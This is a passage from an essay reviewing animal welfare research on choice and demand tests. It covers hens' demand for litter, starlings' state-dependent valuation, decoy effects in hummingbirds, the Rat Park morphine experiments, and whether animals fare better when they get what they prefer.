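The test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a preference. The soiled litter was drier than on many farms, and poor ventilation may have made the floors smell alike. More than half the birds had signs of inflamed feet by the end, which could have put them off walking anywhere except to food. Adding weight to the door also had no effect on how often they went through it, so the extra effort hardly deterred them. Monckton and two colleagues got a similar result with young meat chickens in *Broiler Chicks' Motivation for Different Wood Beddings and Amounts of Soiling* (2020). This makes a fluke less likely, but the two studies could share a weakness in method. Monckton and colleagues still advise farmers to keep litter clean for the birds' health.

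Demand for a larger cage has also been low. Rats worked no harder for a large empty cage than for a standard one. Mice worked to enter a new cage, but its size made little difference. The hens that pecked a key to move a barrier kept their cage above 1,800 square centimetres, slightly more than its original 1,600, only 60 per cent of the time.

Animals do care about space. Calves work to enter a larger pen, where they buck and gallop. Sows work harder for a larger pen as birth approaches, and hens have squeezed through a narrow gap to reach a tunnel where they could pace before laying. These animals had a use for the space and enough time to use it, whereas a few extra centimetres of bare floor for a few minutes provide neither. Patterson-Kane and colleagues recommend offering complete living areas of different sizes for much longer, which few experimenters had done at the time.

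### How much has been repeated, and what has changed

The 2008 review found evidence from more than one laboratory that rats and mice will work for nest boxes or burrows and for nesting material, hens for perches, and pigs for rooting or nesting material. The evidence on pigs is weaker than this suggests, because both papers the review cites there come from Pedersen's team. Several experiments also found evidence that hens demand nest boxes. Many experiments have tested hens' demand for litter, but the results only partly agree.

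Marina von Keyserlingk and Daniel Weary, of the University of British Columbia, co-authored the pasture, brush and 2020 calf experiments, so the work on cows is less independent than one might expect from the number of papers. The Danish experiment is therefore valuable as a test by another group, although its question was somewhat different. The findings on turkeys' litter and on hens' demand for the outdoors each come from one small study.

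Patterson-Kane and colleagues noted that farms and laboratories did not widely provide most of the resources that had strong support. The law on laying hens has changed more than most. An EU directive of 1999 banned barren cages from 2012 and required nests, perches and litter in the cages that replaced them. It is hard to say how much demand tests contributed to this. The experiments by Olsson and Keeling and by Cooper and Appleby came after the directive, though Duncan and Kite's came well before it.

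The link is easier to see in De Jong's later litter experiment, which was part of LayWel, an EU-funded project on housing for laying hens. According to LayWel's *Litter substrates as enrichment components*, one question was whether furnished cages should have to include a dustbathing area as well as somewhere to peck and scratch. The experiment suggests that a dustbathing area would be of limited use to hens if farmers filled it with wood shavings.

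### Fish and invertebrates

By 2008, researchers had trained many species of fish to push a rod for food, mainly to study their daily rhythms, their tastes and their ability to choose a balanced diet. Male Siamese fighting fish also worked to reach a female, or to see a mirror, where they displayed at their reflection as if it were a rival. The mirror result shows that fish will work for something other than food or a mate, but it is hard to use as a guide to keeping them, because a real rival could injure them.

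Operant training has worked even with ants and with *Aplysia*, a sea slug that learned to wave its head in a particular way. This shows that these animals can learn from the results of their actions. Finding out what they want would take a full demand test, and the experimenter would also have to rule out reflexes, because an automatic movement is not evidence that the animal values what follows.

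## When a choice misstates what the animal values

Choice and demand tests assume that an animal takes, or works harder for, whatever it values more. But its choices also depend on its past, what else is on offer, what it can see and the apparatus. Experimenters can correct for most of these influences, though rarely completely.

### Food first met when hungry

Starlings can prefer one of two identical food sources because they were hungrier when they learned about it. In *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings* (2004), twelve wild-caught birds learned to peck two keys of different colours for food, one in sessions when they were hungry and the other in sessions after they had eaten. Both keys gave the same food the same number of times. When the birds were later offered the two keys together, they significantly preferred the one they had used when hungrier.

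*State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice* (Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2005) measured how much worse the "hungry" key could be before this preference disappeared. The other key always delivered food after 10 seconds, while the hungry key's delay was set at 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds. The birds strongly preferred the hungry key when the delays were equal and became indifferent only at 17.5 seconds, so their history with the key made up for a wait 75 per cent longer. It made no difference whether they were hungry when they chose.

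*Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) describes an experiment in which starlings learned about options that delivered food after different delays. They met a 5-second and a 10-second option in one setting, and a 10-second and a 20-second option in another, always one at a time. When they could choose between the two 10-second options, they preferred the one that had been the better of its pair. Starlings waiting for food peck fastest at about the time they expect it to arrive, and their pecking peaked at 10 seconds for both options. Better information about the delays would not change this preference, because the birds had already learned that the delays were the same.

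Other animals behave similarly. The news report *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006) describes locusts that ate peppermint-flavoured grass when hungry and lemon-flavoured grass when less hungry. They later preferred peppermint, and the preference reversed when the researchers swapped the flavours. Cuttlefish normally choose two shrimps over one. But in *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish* (Kuo and Chiao, 2020), they chose the single shrimp significantly more often after six trials in which they had earned a small reward for choosing one shrimp over none. Cuttlefish that had eaten six small shrimps without making any choices still preferred two, so fullness doesn't explain the change.

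Kacelnik and colleagues call the effect of past hunger state-dependent valuation. They think it usually serves animals well in the wild, where a food source that helped in hard times is worth remembering. In a laboratory, it can bias a comparison. If hens learn about food when they are hungry and about litter just after a dustbath, they may later seem to value litter less than if they had first met it after a week without any.

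An experimenter can reduce the problem by having half the animals encounter the first option while in need and the other half encounter the second option while in need. This balances the effect across the group, but each animal's choices remain biased. It is also unclear how many hours without food are equivalent to a day without litter.

Past effort can also raise an option's value. *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules* describes starlings that made either 4 or 16 one-metre flights for the same reward, and later preferred the signal associated with 16. Kacelnik and colleagues point out that these birds were not choosing to work harder, since in the final test they could have either reward without the flights. Still, this complicates demand tests, because the work used to measure how much an animal values something may also increase that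 value. Returning to the lowest work requirement at the end of the experiment would show whether demand had changed, but not which of the two measurements to use.

### A third option

If an animal chooses bed B twice as often as bed A, standard models of animal choice predict that it will still choose B twice as often as A when the experimenter adds bed C, even if C takes most of the choices. Bateson explains one way this prediction can fail. An animal might rank the beds on each quality separately and add the ranks, which is easier than adding up each bed's merits and usually gives much the same answer. The table applies Bateson's numbers to warmth and softness, and a lower sum of ranks is better.

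| Bed | Warmth | Softness | Total merit | Ranks without C | Ranks with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 60 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 60 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 40 | – | 2 + 3 = 5 |

Beds A and B tie until a third bed, C, is added. C is the worst of the three, but it is warmer than B, so B now ranks third for warmth. An animal that compares ranks will then prefer A to B, although neither bed has changed.

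Adding a third option has reversed a preference in hummingbirds. In *Context-dependent, risk-sensitive foraging preferences in wild rufous hummingbirds*, the birds fed from three types of artificial flower, each supplying an average of 30 microlitres of sugar solution. One type always gave the same amount, one varied a little and one varied a lot. When only two types were available, the birds preferred the constant flower to either of the others. When all three were available, they preferred the slightly variable flower to the constant one. Bateson (2002) adds that all four birds tested both ways chose the slightly variable flower for a larger share of their visits when there were three types. If each flower had a fixed value, adding a third type could not have increased that share.

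Some smaller shifts may simply result from careless choices. Suppose a hen picks the best option in 60 per cent of trials and goes left in the rest, while the experimenter shuffles the positions. With two options, she chooses the better one 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, a ratio of 4 to 1. With three, her left turns are split evenly among the options, and she chooses the best one 5.5 times as often as each of the others. Her preference looks stronger only because some of her careless choices now go to the third option.

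Hunger may explain other cases. Animals have to sample a third option that people could read about, and sampling a poor source of food leaves them hungrier. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, tested this with starlings that chose between a large, slow reward and a small, quick one. The researchers added one of two inferior options, which supplied different amounts of food over a session. In a group of six birds, the preference for the large reward tended to be stronger when the added option supplied less food. In a second group of six, the researchers made up the difference with extra food and found no effect. A real effect could easily go undetected in groups of six, but differences in extra food also changed the birds' preference when there was no third option, which supports the hunger explanation.

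Hunger can't easily account for the hummingbirds' reversal, though, because all three flowers supplied the same amount on average. In *Individual differences in decision making by foraging hummingbirds* (2014), rufous hummingbirds again changed their preferences when researchers added a poorer option, and neither energy intake nor comparison with the poorer option explained the changes well. Each bird shifted towards the same option whichever poorer one was present, but the favoured option varied between birds. Species may also differ. Neuroscience News' *How Bats React to the Decoy Effect* reports that an inferior option changed the choices of Jamaican fruit bats, unlike those of frog-eating bats in earlier research.

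All this research concerns food. In housing tests, a third option may affect the choice between the other two simply because animals use some things together and others as substitutes. Bateson suggests that the mink in the weighted-door experiment might have valued toys more if they had not had a pool to play in. The mink valued the raised platform more than the toys, but they tended to dry off on it after swimming, so it might be worth less to them without a pool. A farmer who couldn't afford a pool could therefore be making a mistake by choosing the platform over toys.

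Bateson's remedy is to retest the resources in different combinations. But seven compartments can form 120 sets of two or more, and nobody will test them all. It is more practical to test the combination the animals would live with, though the results may not apply to any other housing.

### Out of sight

Hens' demand for litter seems to depend on whether they can see it. Hens could see the peat in Widowski and Duncan's experiment, where they pushed only somewhat heavier doors for it after living without litter. *Why in earth?* (Olsson and Keeling, 2005) reviews an experiment in which hens chose between two arms of a maze, one leading to peat and the other to a wire floor. Most chose the peat when they could see it. When only a colour marked the arm leading to peat, most failed to choose consistently, though more learned to do so when the researchers ran several trials a day.

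A hen that doesn't work for litter may still want it but not know how to get it. Dawkins and Beardsley found in 1986 that hens pecked a key no more for litter than for a bare wooden floor. But when the hens only had to break a beam of light, they did work for litter. Dawkins and Beardsley concluded that the hens had not connected pecking the key with getting litter. Repeating a test with different apparatus can expose such false negatives. If the two versions disagree, the positive result is usually more informative, because an animal can fail to work for something it wants for many reasons.

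The role of sight matters because researchers disagree about what hens without litter feel. Widowski and Hemsworth explain that scientists coined the term "behavioural need" for behaviour that, if prevented, would lead to frustration or another unpleasant state that would cause suffering. If dustbathing is such a need, the hen's urge to do it builds up whether or not she has litter. Widowski and Duncan favour an "opportunity" model, in which a hen that never sees litter misses a pleasure but does not suffer.

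Several findings support the need model. Hens dustbathe more after going without litter, and make the movements of dustbathing even on bare floors. According to Olsson and Keeling, hens used to dustbathing make a call associated with frustration when they can't do it. In one experiment, hens that had lived on sand for almost three years had higher levels of a stress hormone after moving to wire. Before the move, their levels had been similar to those of hens reared on wire. This suggests that losing litter is stressful, but it provides little evidence about hens that have never had it.

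Dustbathing movements on bare floors are also ambiguous. Hens usually make them beside the feed trough and seem to treat the feed as dust, so the sight of it may be prompting the movements. The hens that moved from sand to wire did not dustbathe for the first 20 days, which is hard to explain if the urge to do so builds up steadily.

Widowski and Duncan say that their results are very difficult to explain with the need model. That claim seems too strong for an experiment with ten hens, especially since the hens dustbathed in significantly more trials when they had been living without litter. Olsson and Keeling think the truth probably lies between the two models. Fresh peat can prompt a hen to dustbathe even if she has done so recently, and a hen that has gone long enough without dustbathing will go through the motions even when there is no litter.

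Even if hens work only for litter they can see, they could still suffer without it. Patterson-Kane and colleagues point out that animals may not have evolved to search for something that was always available in the wild. A hen could then be frustrated without trying to get litter, and no demand test would detect this.

An experimenter can run the test with the resource visible and again with it hidden, after checking that the animals know where it is. Warburton and Mason (2003), in *Is out of sight out of mind?*, give two reasons why the results might differ. Seeing or smelling a resource could make an animal want it more, or it could give the animal the information it wanted, so that getting closer is no longer worth the work. Which version to rely on depends on the question. The hidden version is closer to the situation of a hen in a bare cage, while the visible one is a better guide to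 whether she would use litter if she had it.

### When work is not a cost

Demand tests are based on the assumption that an animal would avoid work if it could. In 1963, the psychologist Glen Jensen offered about 200 rats food in a bowl and food from a dispenser that they had to operate with a pedal. The rats got some of their food from the dispenser. Researchers have since seen the same behaviour, called contrafreeloading, in many species, though domestic cats prefer food they don't have to work for.

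One explanation is that the animals are gathering information. A starling that keeps checking a more difficult source will know where to go when the easy one runs out. Hungry starlings do less of this, as one would expect if they have no time to spare. Franks concludes more broadly that animals value effort and learning, which appear in economic models only as burdens.

On either account, an animal that presses a lever gets something besides the reward. This need not affect a comparison between two resources that require the same work, because the benefit of working may be equal for both. But it makes results hard to interpret when only a few presses are required, since those presses may be no burden to the animal. It could also bias comparisons with food. If hungry animals work only for the food, while well-fed animals work for a toy partly to have something to do, the toy will look more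 valuable relative to food than it is.

The usual remedy is to include an empty compartment that takes as much work to enter as the others, as in the mink experiment, and to count only the work an animal does beyond what it does to enter the empty one. This assumes that working appeals to the animal equally, whatever the compartment contains. Animals may also work to explore the empty compartment, especially if their home cage is dull.

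Food for a hungry animal provides a benchmark at the other end of the scale, but the benchmark depends on how the experimenter presents the food. *Responses of farmed silver foxes (Vulpes vulpes) to excessive food availability* (Hovland, Mason and colleagues, 2007) investigated earlier signs that foxes with too much food eat erratically and avoid cages containing food except when eating. In one of its tests, foxes spent about 4 hours a day in the compartment with food and about 12 in an empty cage. The paper recommends giving foxes only enough food to maintain their weight, which makes the benchmark steadier. The benchmark still applies to only one level of hunger, because every other resource would look less important if the fox were hungrier.

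### Doors, interruptions and companions

Hutson and Haskell's sows stopped preferring to give birth on soil once a door controlled their access to it, but they kept earning about as much access as before. This is a particular problem for demand tests, because a demand curve based on door openings would have shown that the sows still valued the soil. Only a record of where they gave birth revealed that the soil had lost its main use. Patterson-Kane and colleagues' explanation, that the door made the soil seem less safe, is plausible but untested.

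One suggestion is to replace the door with a narrow or steep passage. Rats, for example, have climbed steeper tunnels to reach an enriched cage arranged vertically than to reach one arranged horizontally. A passage would show whether sows want soil when they can rely on reaching it, but not how much they want soil behind a gate that a farmer sometimes closes. A slope also tests fitness and sure-footedness, not just motivation.

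Cutting a reward short can also make it less valuable to the animal. A full dustbath takes roughly 20 minutes, but in one comparison of food and litter that Olsson and Keeling review, hens had only five minutes in the litter during the first three trials. A hen can eat a useful amount in that time, but interrupting a dustbath may make it unpleasant. But hens in another laboratory worked for as little as 150 seconds of litter, perhaps because they could also scratch and peck in it.

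Longer rewards let animals finish what they start, and tests lasting days can cover activities they do only at certain times. However, a long visit may satisfy an animal for the rest of the day. The experimenter then learns that the animal wanted one visit, but has few further choices from which to judge how much it wanted more visits.

Testing animals alone can also distort their choices, and Patterson-Kane and colleagues recommend testing social species in groups. In *Social context affects the motivation of laboratory mice*, Sherwin (2003) found that the effect of company depends on the resource. Trained mice worked to get from one cage into a second, which offered either a running wheel or extra space. When they had cage-mates in the first cage, they visited the wheel less often and ran less, but visited the extra space just as often. They also spent longer in the second cage, whichever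 resource it contained.

These mice may have stayed away longer because they wanted a break from their companions. If so, the time they spent with the wheel partly measured their wish to get away. Group testing is more realistic, but it doesn't separate an animal's interest in a resource from its interest in joining or avoiding the others. An experimenter would have to vary both the company and the resource to separate them.

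### The experimenter's menu

An animal can choose only among the options researchers provide. Franks argues that leaving an option out effectively sets its value to zero, and that researchers tend to leave out the same kinds of options. Because welfare science developed around intensive farming, they have mostly tested things that would fit into existing housing. They have rarely asked whether animals want to protect their young or have sex, and this approach leaves out the most basic question, whether animals want to leave captivity.

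An untested option has an unknown value, but this is easily forgotten when someone turns the results into a list of priorities. An AI working from such a list could treat untested options as worthless unless it recorded which ones they were.

Experimenters can offer a wider range of options by starting with a whole environment that seems good and then finding out which parts of it matter. Patterson-Kane and colleagues recommend this, citing Dawkins's early comparison of cages with an outdoor run. A run contains light, plants, insects and much else that an experimenter might not have listed. But people still have to choose the environment, and they may not notice a smell or sound that matters to the animal.

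Experimenters can also misunderstand what an animal is choosing. Calves that could switch a light on and off kept it on for 74 per cent of the day. They may have wanted light, but Franks notes that animals in such tests may instead want control over their surroundings. In another experiment Franks cites, capuchin monkeys sometimes chose food they were known to dislike, apparently to gain control or learn about the options. An experimenter could test whether calves want light or control by comparing a switch with automatic lighting that follows the same pattern.

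Franks goes further, arguing that demand tests are badly suited to measuring how much an animal values having any choice at all. An animal in a demand test learns how things work, explores and decides what to do, all of which may be new to an animal from a bare cage. Suppose that having any choice is worth S to the animal, the resource is worth R, and the effort of working for it subtracts C. If the animal works, it gets S + R − C, and if it doesn't, it still gets S. The difference is R − C, so the test can reveal the value of the resource but not the value of having a choice. Offering more choices as the reward doesn't solve this, because the animal can already choose whether to work for them. Franks's argument doesn't establish how large S is.

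Franks suggests using conditioned place preference instead, because it requires fewer decisions from the animal. An experimenter could let an animal control its food or light in one compartment, provide the same food or light without control in another, and later see which compartment the animal prefers when both are empty. A strong preference for the compartment where it had control would be good evidence that animals value control, but a weak preference would be hard to interpret, since the same method found little preference for extra food even in very hungry chickens.

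## When getting what it wants does not serve the animal

Even an experimenter who avoids all these errors learns only what the animal wants, and getting it may not make the animal better off. In the wild, what an animal wants is usually good for it. Fraser and Matthews expect natural selection to give an animal preferences that protect its health and its young, provided it lives in surroundings like those where its species evolved. Farms, laboratories and homes can differ so much from those surroundings that the animal's preferences no longer protect it.

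### Harms an animal can't foresee or detect

A trap-nest is a nest box that shuts behind a hen when she goes in to lay, so that breeders can record which egg is hers. She may then wait for hours without food, water or company until someone lets her out, yet hens keep using these nests. In a 1978 passage that Fraser and Matthews quote, Duncan argued that animals can't be expected to weigh long-term consequences as people would, and often take an immediate reward over a larger one later. A hen about to lay wants a nest, and she may enter for that reason alone. Her return therefore doesn't prove that she doesn't mind the confinement, or that she minds it less than laying somewhere else.

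Hens aren't completely short-sighted. *The Gordon Memorial Lecture* (Nicol, 2023) describes an experiment in which hens could peck one key for 3 seconds of food after a 2-second wait, or another for 22 seconds of food after a 6-second wait. They generally chose the longer wait. But they waited only four more seconds for about seven times as much time with the food, which doesn't show that they can foresee an afternoon shut in a trap-nest. A hen's decision to enter the trap-nest can't show how much she will want to leave, so a better test would give her a weighted door to push once she had laid and measure her effort.

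An animal's appetites can also suit its ancestors' lives better than its own. Wild carnivores often fail many times before they catch anything and then have to compete for the carcass, so they benefit from eating fast whenever they can. Dawkins (2023), in *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*, points out that the same habit can easily make a pet dog overeat.

Animals can't sense some dangers at all and have trouble learning to avoid others. Many fish swim away from water polluted with copper, but they generally don't avoid phenol or selenium, even at lethal levels. Rats quickly learn to avoid a poisoned food by its flavour but not by its colour or the size of its pellets, presumably because they don't readily connect feeling ill with what the food looked like.

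A choice test can be informative about one hazard and useless for another. Dawkins reports that pigs and chickens avoid ammonia at only 10 parts per million, so a farmer could use their choices to set a barn's ventilation. The farmer couldn't use those choices to detect carbon monoxide, which has no smell. Fraser and Matthews advise researchers to offer choices that the species probably evolved to make and that the individual makes in ordinary life. This is sensible, but it excludes many decisions that people have to make for captive animals, such as whether to vaccinate them.

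Health is also hard to offer as an option. Franks remarks that it is easier to ask a zebrafish whether it wants bloodworms than whether it wants to feel healthy. Many animals refuse a food after it has made them sick once, so they evidently want to avoid feeling sick. But a demand test on the food won't measure that want, and wants that are easy to test can look stronger than the others.

### Drugs, running wheels and liking

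An animal dependent on a drug may work hard for it without preferring its present state to being free of the drug. Patterson-Kane and colleagues raise this as a reason not to assume that an animal benefits from whatever it works for. Pressing a lever can get the animal its next dose but can't free it from the dependence.

They think a running wheel can have a similar hold on an animal. Rodents kept in good conditions will work for access to a wheel, and Franks notes that wild ones run in them too, so wanting to run is not unhealthy in itself. But in a bare cage, or on a very restricted diet, some animals run so much that they lose a dangerous amount of weight, and their brains show changes like those in addiction. Patterson-Kane and colleagues think keepers should prevent harmful activities, including the fights that males of some species will work for, but suggest that the animals may then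 need other excitement, such as exploration or play.

Neuroscientists have found that the brain systems for wanting a reward and for liking it can operate separately. Much of this research is by Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson of the University of Michigan. To measure liking, researchers film a rat's face as it tastes something, because rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, will starve next to food, yet they still lick their lips when someone puts sugar in their mouths. Injecting amphetamine into a part of the brain where it raises dopamine makes rats work harder for sugar when they meet a cue for it, but they show no sign of liking the sugar more. Demand tests measure wanting, so they could overstate how much an animal likes a reward. However, the clearest evidence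 that wanting and liking can differ comes from studies of drugs and brain damage, which give little reason to doubt that a healthy hen enjoys the peat she works for.

### Morphine in the cage and in the colony

An animal may also want something only because of how it lives. The best-known evidence comes from the Rat Park experiments, which Bruce Alexander and colleagues began at Simon Fraser University in Canada in the late 1970s. In the 1978 experiment, some rats lived alone in standard laboratory cages and others together in an open box with 8.8 square metres of floor. *Influence of housing conditions on the acquisition of intravenous heroin and cocaine* (Bozarth, Murray and Wise, 1989) gives the size of such colonies as 16 to 22 rats.

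For 57 days, the rats could drink only a morphine solution, except on occasional days when they could choose between morphine and water. They then went through three-day cycles that earlier researchers had used to make caged rats drink more morphine. On the choice days, the isolated rats drank significantly more morphine than the social ones. Over the cycles, the isolated rats' intake rose and the social rats' intake fell. A follow-up used sweetened morphine and compared intake relative to body weight. During the phase when the rats drank the most, isolated females took five times as much morphine as colony females, and isolated males took sixteen times as much as colony males.

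The rats' current housing seems to have mattered more than their upbringing. In *Effect of early and later colony housing on oral ingestion of morphine* (1981), rats that lived in the colony during the test drank less morphine than isolated rats, but no less of the control solutions. Colony rats that had previously lived alone drank significantly more morphine than lifelong colony rats only at the weakest concentration. The paper suggests that colony rats drank less because morphine interferes with the complex behaviour of normal rat life, which a rat alone in a cage has little chance to perform anyway.

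Later attempts to repeat the main result have had mixed success. In 1996, Bruce Petrie reported that housing was not the main influence on how much morphine rats drank. Petrie's caged and colony rats both took less interest in morphine than Alexander's caged rats had, and Petrie suggested that they differed genetically from Alexander's. That is plausible, since housing affected morphine intake more in one strain than in the other in another experiment with 30 rats from each of two strains.

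Studies of other opioids have also found less dramatic results. In *Incubation of Oxycodone Craving Following Adult-Onset and Adolescent-Onset Oxycodone Self-Administration* (2021), rats took about as much oxycodone whether they lived alone or in groups. Group-housed rats sought the drug less 15 days after it was withdrawn, but this reduction was clear only in rats that had started taking it in adolescence. In *Environmental Enrichment Attenuates Fentanyl-Seeking Behavior and Protects against Stress-Induced Reinstatement* (2026), Higginbotham, Dearman and colleagues gave some rats a changing supply of new objects in their cages. These rats learned to take fentanyl as readily as the others but later took less of it.

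The broader idea has held up better than the original experiment. The colony differed from the cages in company, space and much else, so nobody could say which difference mattered. But according to *From concepts to treatment* (2022), many controlled experiments have since reduced rats' intake of drugs, including cocaine, nicotine, alcohol and heroin, by offering them another reward, such as sweet water, food or company.

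*Addiction Classics*, a review of the Rat Park studies, says that retellings leave out the original authors' caution. Franks, for example, writes that better housing turned the rats' strong motivation for opioids into an aversion, but the 1978 experiment found only that rats in better housing drank less of the drug.

An isolated rat's demand for morphine may be real, and a keeper could satisfy it by giving the rat morphine. But company and space would probably do the rat more good, and might also reduce its demand for the drug. A demand test in the isolation cage would miss this unless the experimenter also offered company.

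Poor conditions can suppress wants too. Franks cites experiments in which pigs and horses with poor welfare were not motivated to get sugar water, which healthy animals normally like. If a keeper treated this lack of demand as a lack of need, the animals in the worst state would get the least. But a want that arises from a bad situation can still be worth satisfying. An animal in pain may work for a painkiller that it would otherwise ignore, and the painkiller helps.

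### The pig that wants a stall

A gestation stall is a metal enclosure so narrow that a pregnant sow can't turn round in it. Franks asks whether a sow would have good welfare if scientists could make her want to live there. Gene editing may make this possible. People have already changed what animals want by breeding farm animals that are less inclined to flee or escape, greyhounds that want to run and retrievers that want to retrieve.

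The European Food Safety Authority's *Welfare of pigs on farm* (2022) identifies the main problems for sows in stalls as restricted movement, difficulty resting, group stress, prolonged hunger and the inability to explore or forage. Bedding can make resting easier, but the sow can only move around and explore if she is taken out of the stall. Much of this harm depends on what sows want. A sow with no wish to explore would not feel frustrated at being unable to, although standing still for months could weaken her muscles and bones.

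It would be odd to disregard the altered sow's want for the stall just because people created it. Breeders made retrievers keen on fetching, and nobody thinks fetching does them no good for that reason. Forcing the sow out of the stall might distress her, and her preference would be a reason to let her stay, though not a reason to have made her that way. An ordinary sow in a good pen can explore, forage and build a nest, but the altered sow may have lost the capacity to enjoy any of these. A choice test would not reveal the loss, because she would choose the stall every time.

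Changing what animals want isn't always bad for them, though. Selection for fast growth has left the broiler breeders in the feeding experiments unable to be both healthy and full, which welfare scientists call the broiler breeder paradox. Dawkins explains that natural selection would have eliminated birds that grew too fast to walk or reproduce, whereas people can keep such birds alive and breed from them. A slower-growing bird with a smaller appetite could eat its fill and stay healthy. Breeding such a bird would also change what an animal wants to suit captivity, but the bird would benefit, unlike the sow.

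It can be hard to tell whether an unusual want calls for a change in the surroundings or in the animal. Franks and colleagues found that rats differ in how much they work to keep their surroundings dark, which is safer for a rat than bright light. The rats most concerned with darkness were the least stressed, judging by their droppings. We can't tell from their choices alone whether the others simply cared less about safety, in which case their keepers could leave them alone, or whether their lack of interest was a sign that they were coping badly.

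### Do animals do better with what they prefer?

These examples could all be exceptions to a rule that animals benefit from getting what they prefer. But in 2008, Patterson-Kane and colleagues wrote that researchers had still not tested that rule in general, or established how strong a demand has to be before leaving it unmet harms the animal.

Nicol, Caplen and colleagues (2009), in *Associations between welfare indicators and environmental choice in laying hens*, looked for a link between hens' choices and their welfare, as part of the 40-week project that also tested whether hens' choices are transitive. They recorded more than 100 responses from each of 60 hens during each paired comparison of environments, then checked which responses went with the environment that the individual hen chose. In the environments they preferred, hens had lower body temperature and blood glucose, digested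 their feed better, groomed themselves more and reacted less to novelty. They also had a lower ratio of heterophils to lymphocytes, two types of white blood cell, which tends to rise under stress. But many other supposed signs of good or bad welfare had no connection with the hens' choices.

With so many measurements, a few links could arise by chance. A later experiment retested some of them. Paul, Browne and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing animal welfare*, put 30 hens in pens with the things hens generally prefer, including deep wood shavings, a dustbath, high perches and regular treats. Another 30 lived in half the space on wire floors, with four hours of white noise on a typical day and small frights such as recorded dog barks.

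After 24 weeks, the hens in the better pens were heavier and had drier droppings and denser leg bones. Their hearts beat more slowly when someone held them, at 309 beats a minute against 330. The groups did not differ in levels of the stress hormone corticosterone, the white-cell ratio, the condition of their feet or how often they attacked one another. The white-cell result fails to repeat one of the 2009 findings, at least for pens that suit most hens.

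Paul and colleagues made 168 comparisons between preferences and these physical and behavioural measures. About eight would have been significant by chance at the usual threshold, and more than twenty were, though not all of them favoured the preferred pens. Differences in claw length and time spent foraging on the ground are among those that survive the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. These two are weak evidence about welfare in general, because only one group had shavings to scratch in. Denser bones benefit a hen, but they may come from exercise in a larger pen with higher perches, so they don't show that satisfying a preference is good for her whatever she prefers.

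To find out what each hen wanted, the researchers ended the experiment by letting her choose seven times between a pen like her own and one like the pen all the hens had lived in during the first phase. This earlier pen was plainer than the better pens but had shavings and a dustbath, which the poor pens lacked. Most hens from the better pens preferred their own, but so did 7 of the 28 tested from the poor pens. Hens that preferred their own pens had slower pulses. They also had lower blood glucose after six weeks, but not after 24.

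The researchers also trained 24 of the hens to expect a mealworm when they pecked at one shade of orange and a puff of air when they pecked at another. Hens that preferred their own pens pecked more readily at shades in between, which suggests a more optimistic mood. This effect had disappeared by 24 weeks and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Of the 29 hens that preferred their own pens, 22 lived in the better ones, so the experiment couldn't fully separate the benefit of a good pen from the benefit of having the pen they preferred.

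Hemsworth (2009), in *Improving the scientific assessment of poultry welfare*, describes a design that could test whether frustrating a hen's preference harms her. The researchers picked 12 hens that usually chose dust over company and 12 that usually chose company. For six weeks, half of each group went without dust and the other half without company. If frustrating a preference does harm, losing dust should be worse for the hens that preferred it. The report came out before the team had finished analysing the results, and Hemsworth advised researchers in the meantime to back up preference tests with evidence on health, stress and abnormal behaviour.

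Agreement between preferences and other measures is also easy to over-interpret. In the 2023 lecture, Nicol describes a hen's preference as a possible gold standard for judging the other measures. Researchers who use it that way may drop measures that don't match the hens' choices, treating them as poor measures of welfare. The remaining measures will then agree with preference because researchers selected them for doing so, which means they aren't independent evidence that hens benefit from getting what they prefer. Strong bones and survival are better evidence, because they matter to the hen whether or not they match her choices.

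### Sows and rubber mats

An animal can also fail to work for something that would help it. Elmore, Garner and colleagues (2012), in *If You Knew What Was Good For You!*, tested sows in bare gestation stalls. The sows pressed a panel to enter another stall that contained extra food, a rubber mat, a cotton rope or an empty trough. The number of presses required rose with each access, and the highest number a sow completed measured her motivation (Elmore, *The impact of environmentally enriched housing on sow motivation, behavior and welfare*). The sows worked hardest for food. They worked no harder for the mat than for the empty trough, although earlier research had found that softer floors are good for sows.

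The sows may not have connected pressing a panel with lying more comfortably later. They were also on commercial rations, so they may have been too hungry to care much about the floor. Yet hunger didn't remove every other interest, as *The Value of Environmental Enrichments to Gestating Sows* (Elmore, Garner and colleagues, 2011) reports that sows in stalls did work for a trough of compost. Sows in a group pen preferred to rest on mats when they could simply lie down on them, but sows in stalls showed no such preference when they had to work for a mat.

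The mats' benefits are less certain than the title of the 2012 paper implies. *Indicators of improved gestation housing of sows* (2023) cites several studies in which mats made resting more comfortable. But *Do Rubber Floor Mats Prevent Lameness in Gestating Sows* (2021), a trial on three French farms, found that sows on mats had as many scratches as sows on concrete, were in no better bodily condition and were dirtier by the end of pregnancy, because slurry didn't drain off the mats. A sow that ignores a filthy mat may be judging it correctly, so the case for providing mats despite her indifference depends on the mat.

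### What a health check catches

Dawkins accepts that animals sometimes choose what harms them. She replies that what they want is only half of welfare, and that people have to balance it against long-term health, as they do for themselves. This deals with many of the failures. Phenol in the water, an overfull dog bowl and a wheel that exhausts a starving rat all count against an animal's welfare because they damage its health. A mat that prevented lameness would count towards a sow's welfare even if she never pressed a panel for it. But people have to know about the danger or benefit, and they can't learn about it from the animal's choices.

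The trap-nest is different because a few hours in a box may leave a hen healthy. Dawkins's other question, whether the hen has what she wants, can still reveal the problem if people keep asking it after the door has shut, because a hen who wanted to go in may now want to get out.

For the broiler breeders, the health check identifies the conflict but doesn't resolve it. Dawkins calls for a balance but doesn't say how much extra risk of lameness is acceptable to spare the birds a day of hunger. People would have to judge that on the birds' behalf, because neither a veterinary examination nor a demand curve can settle it.

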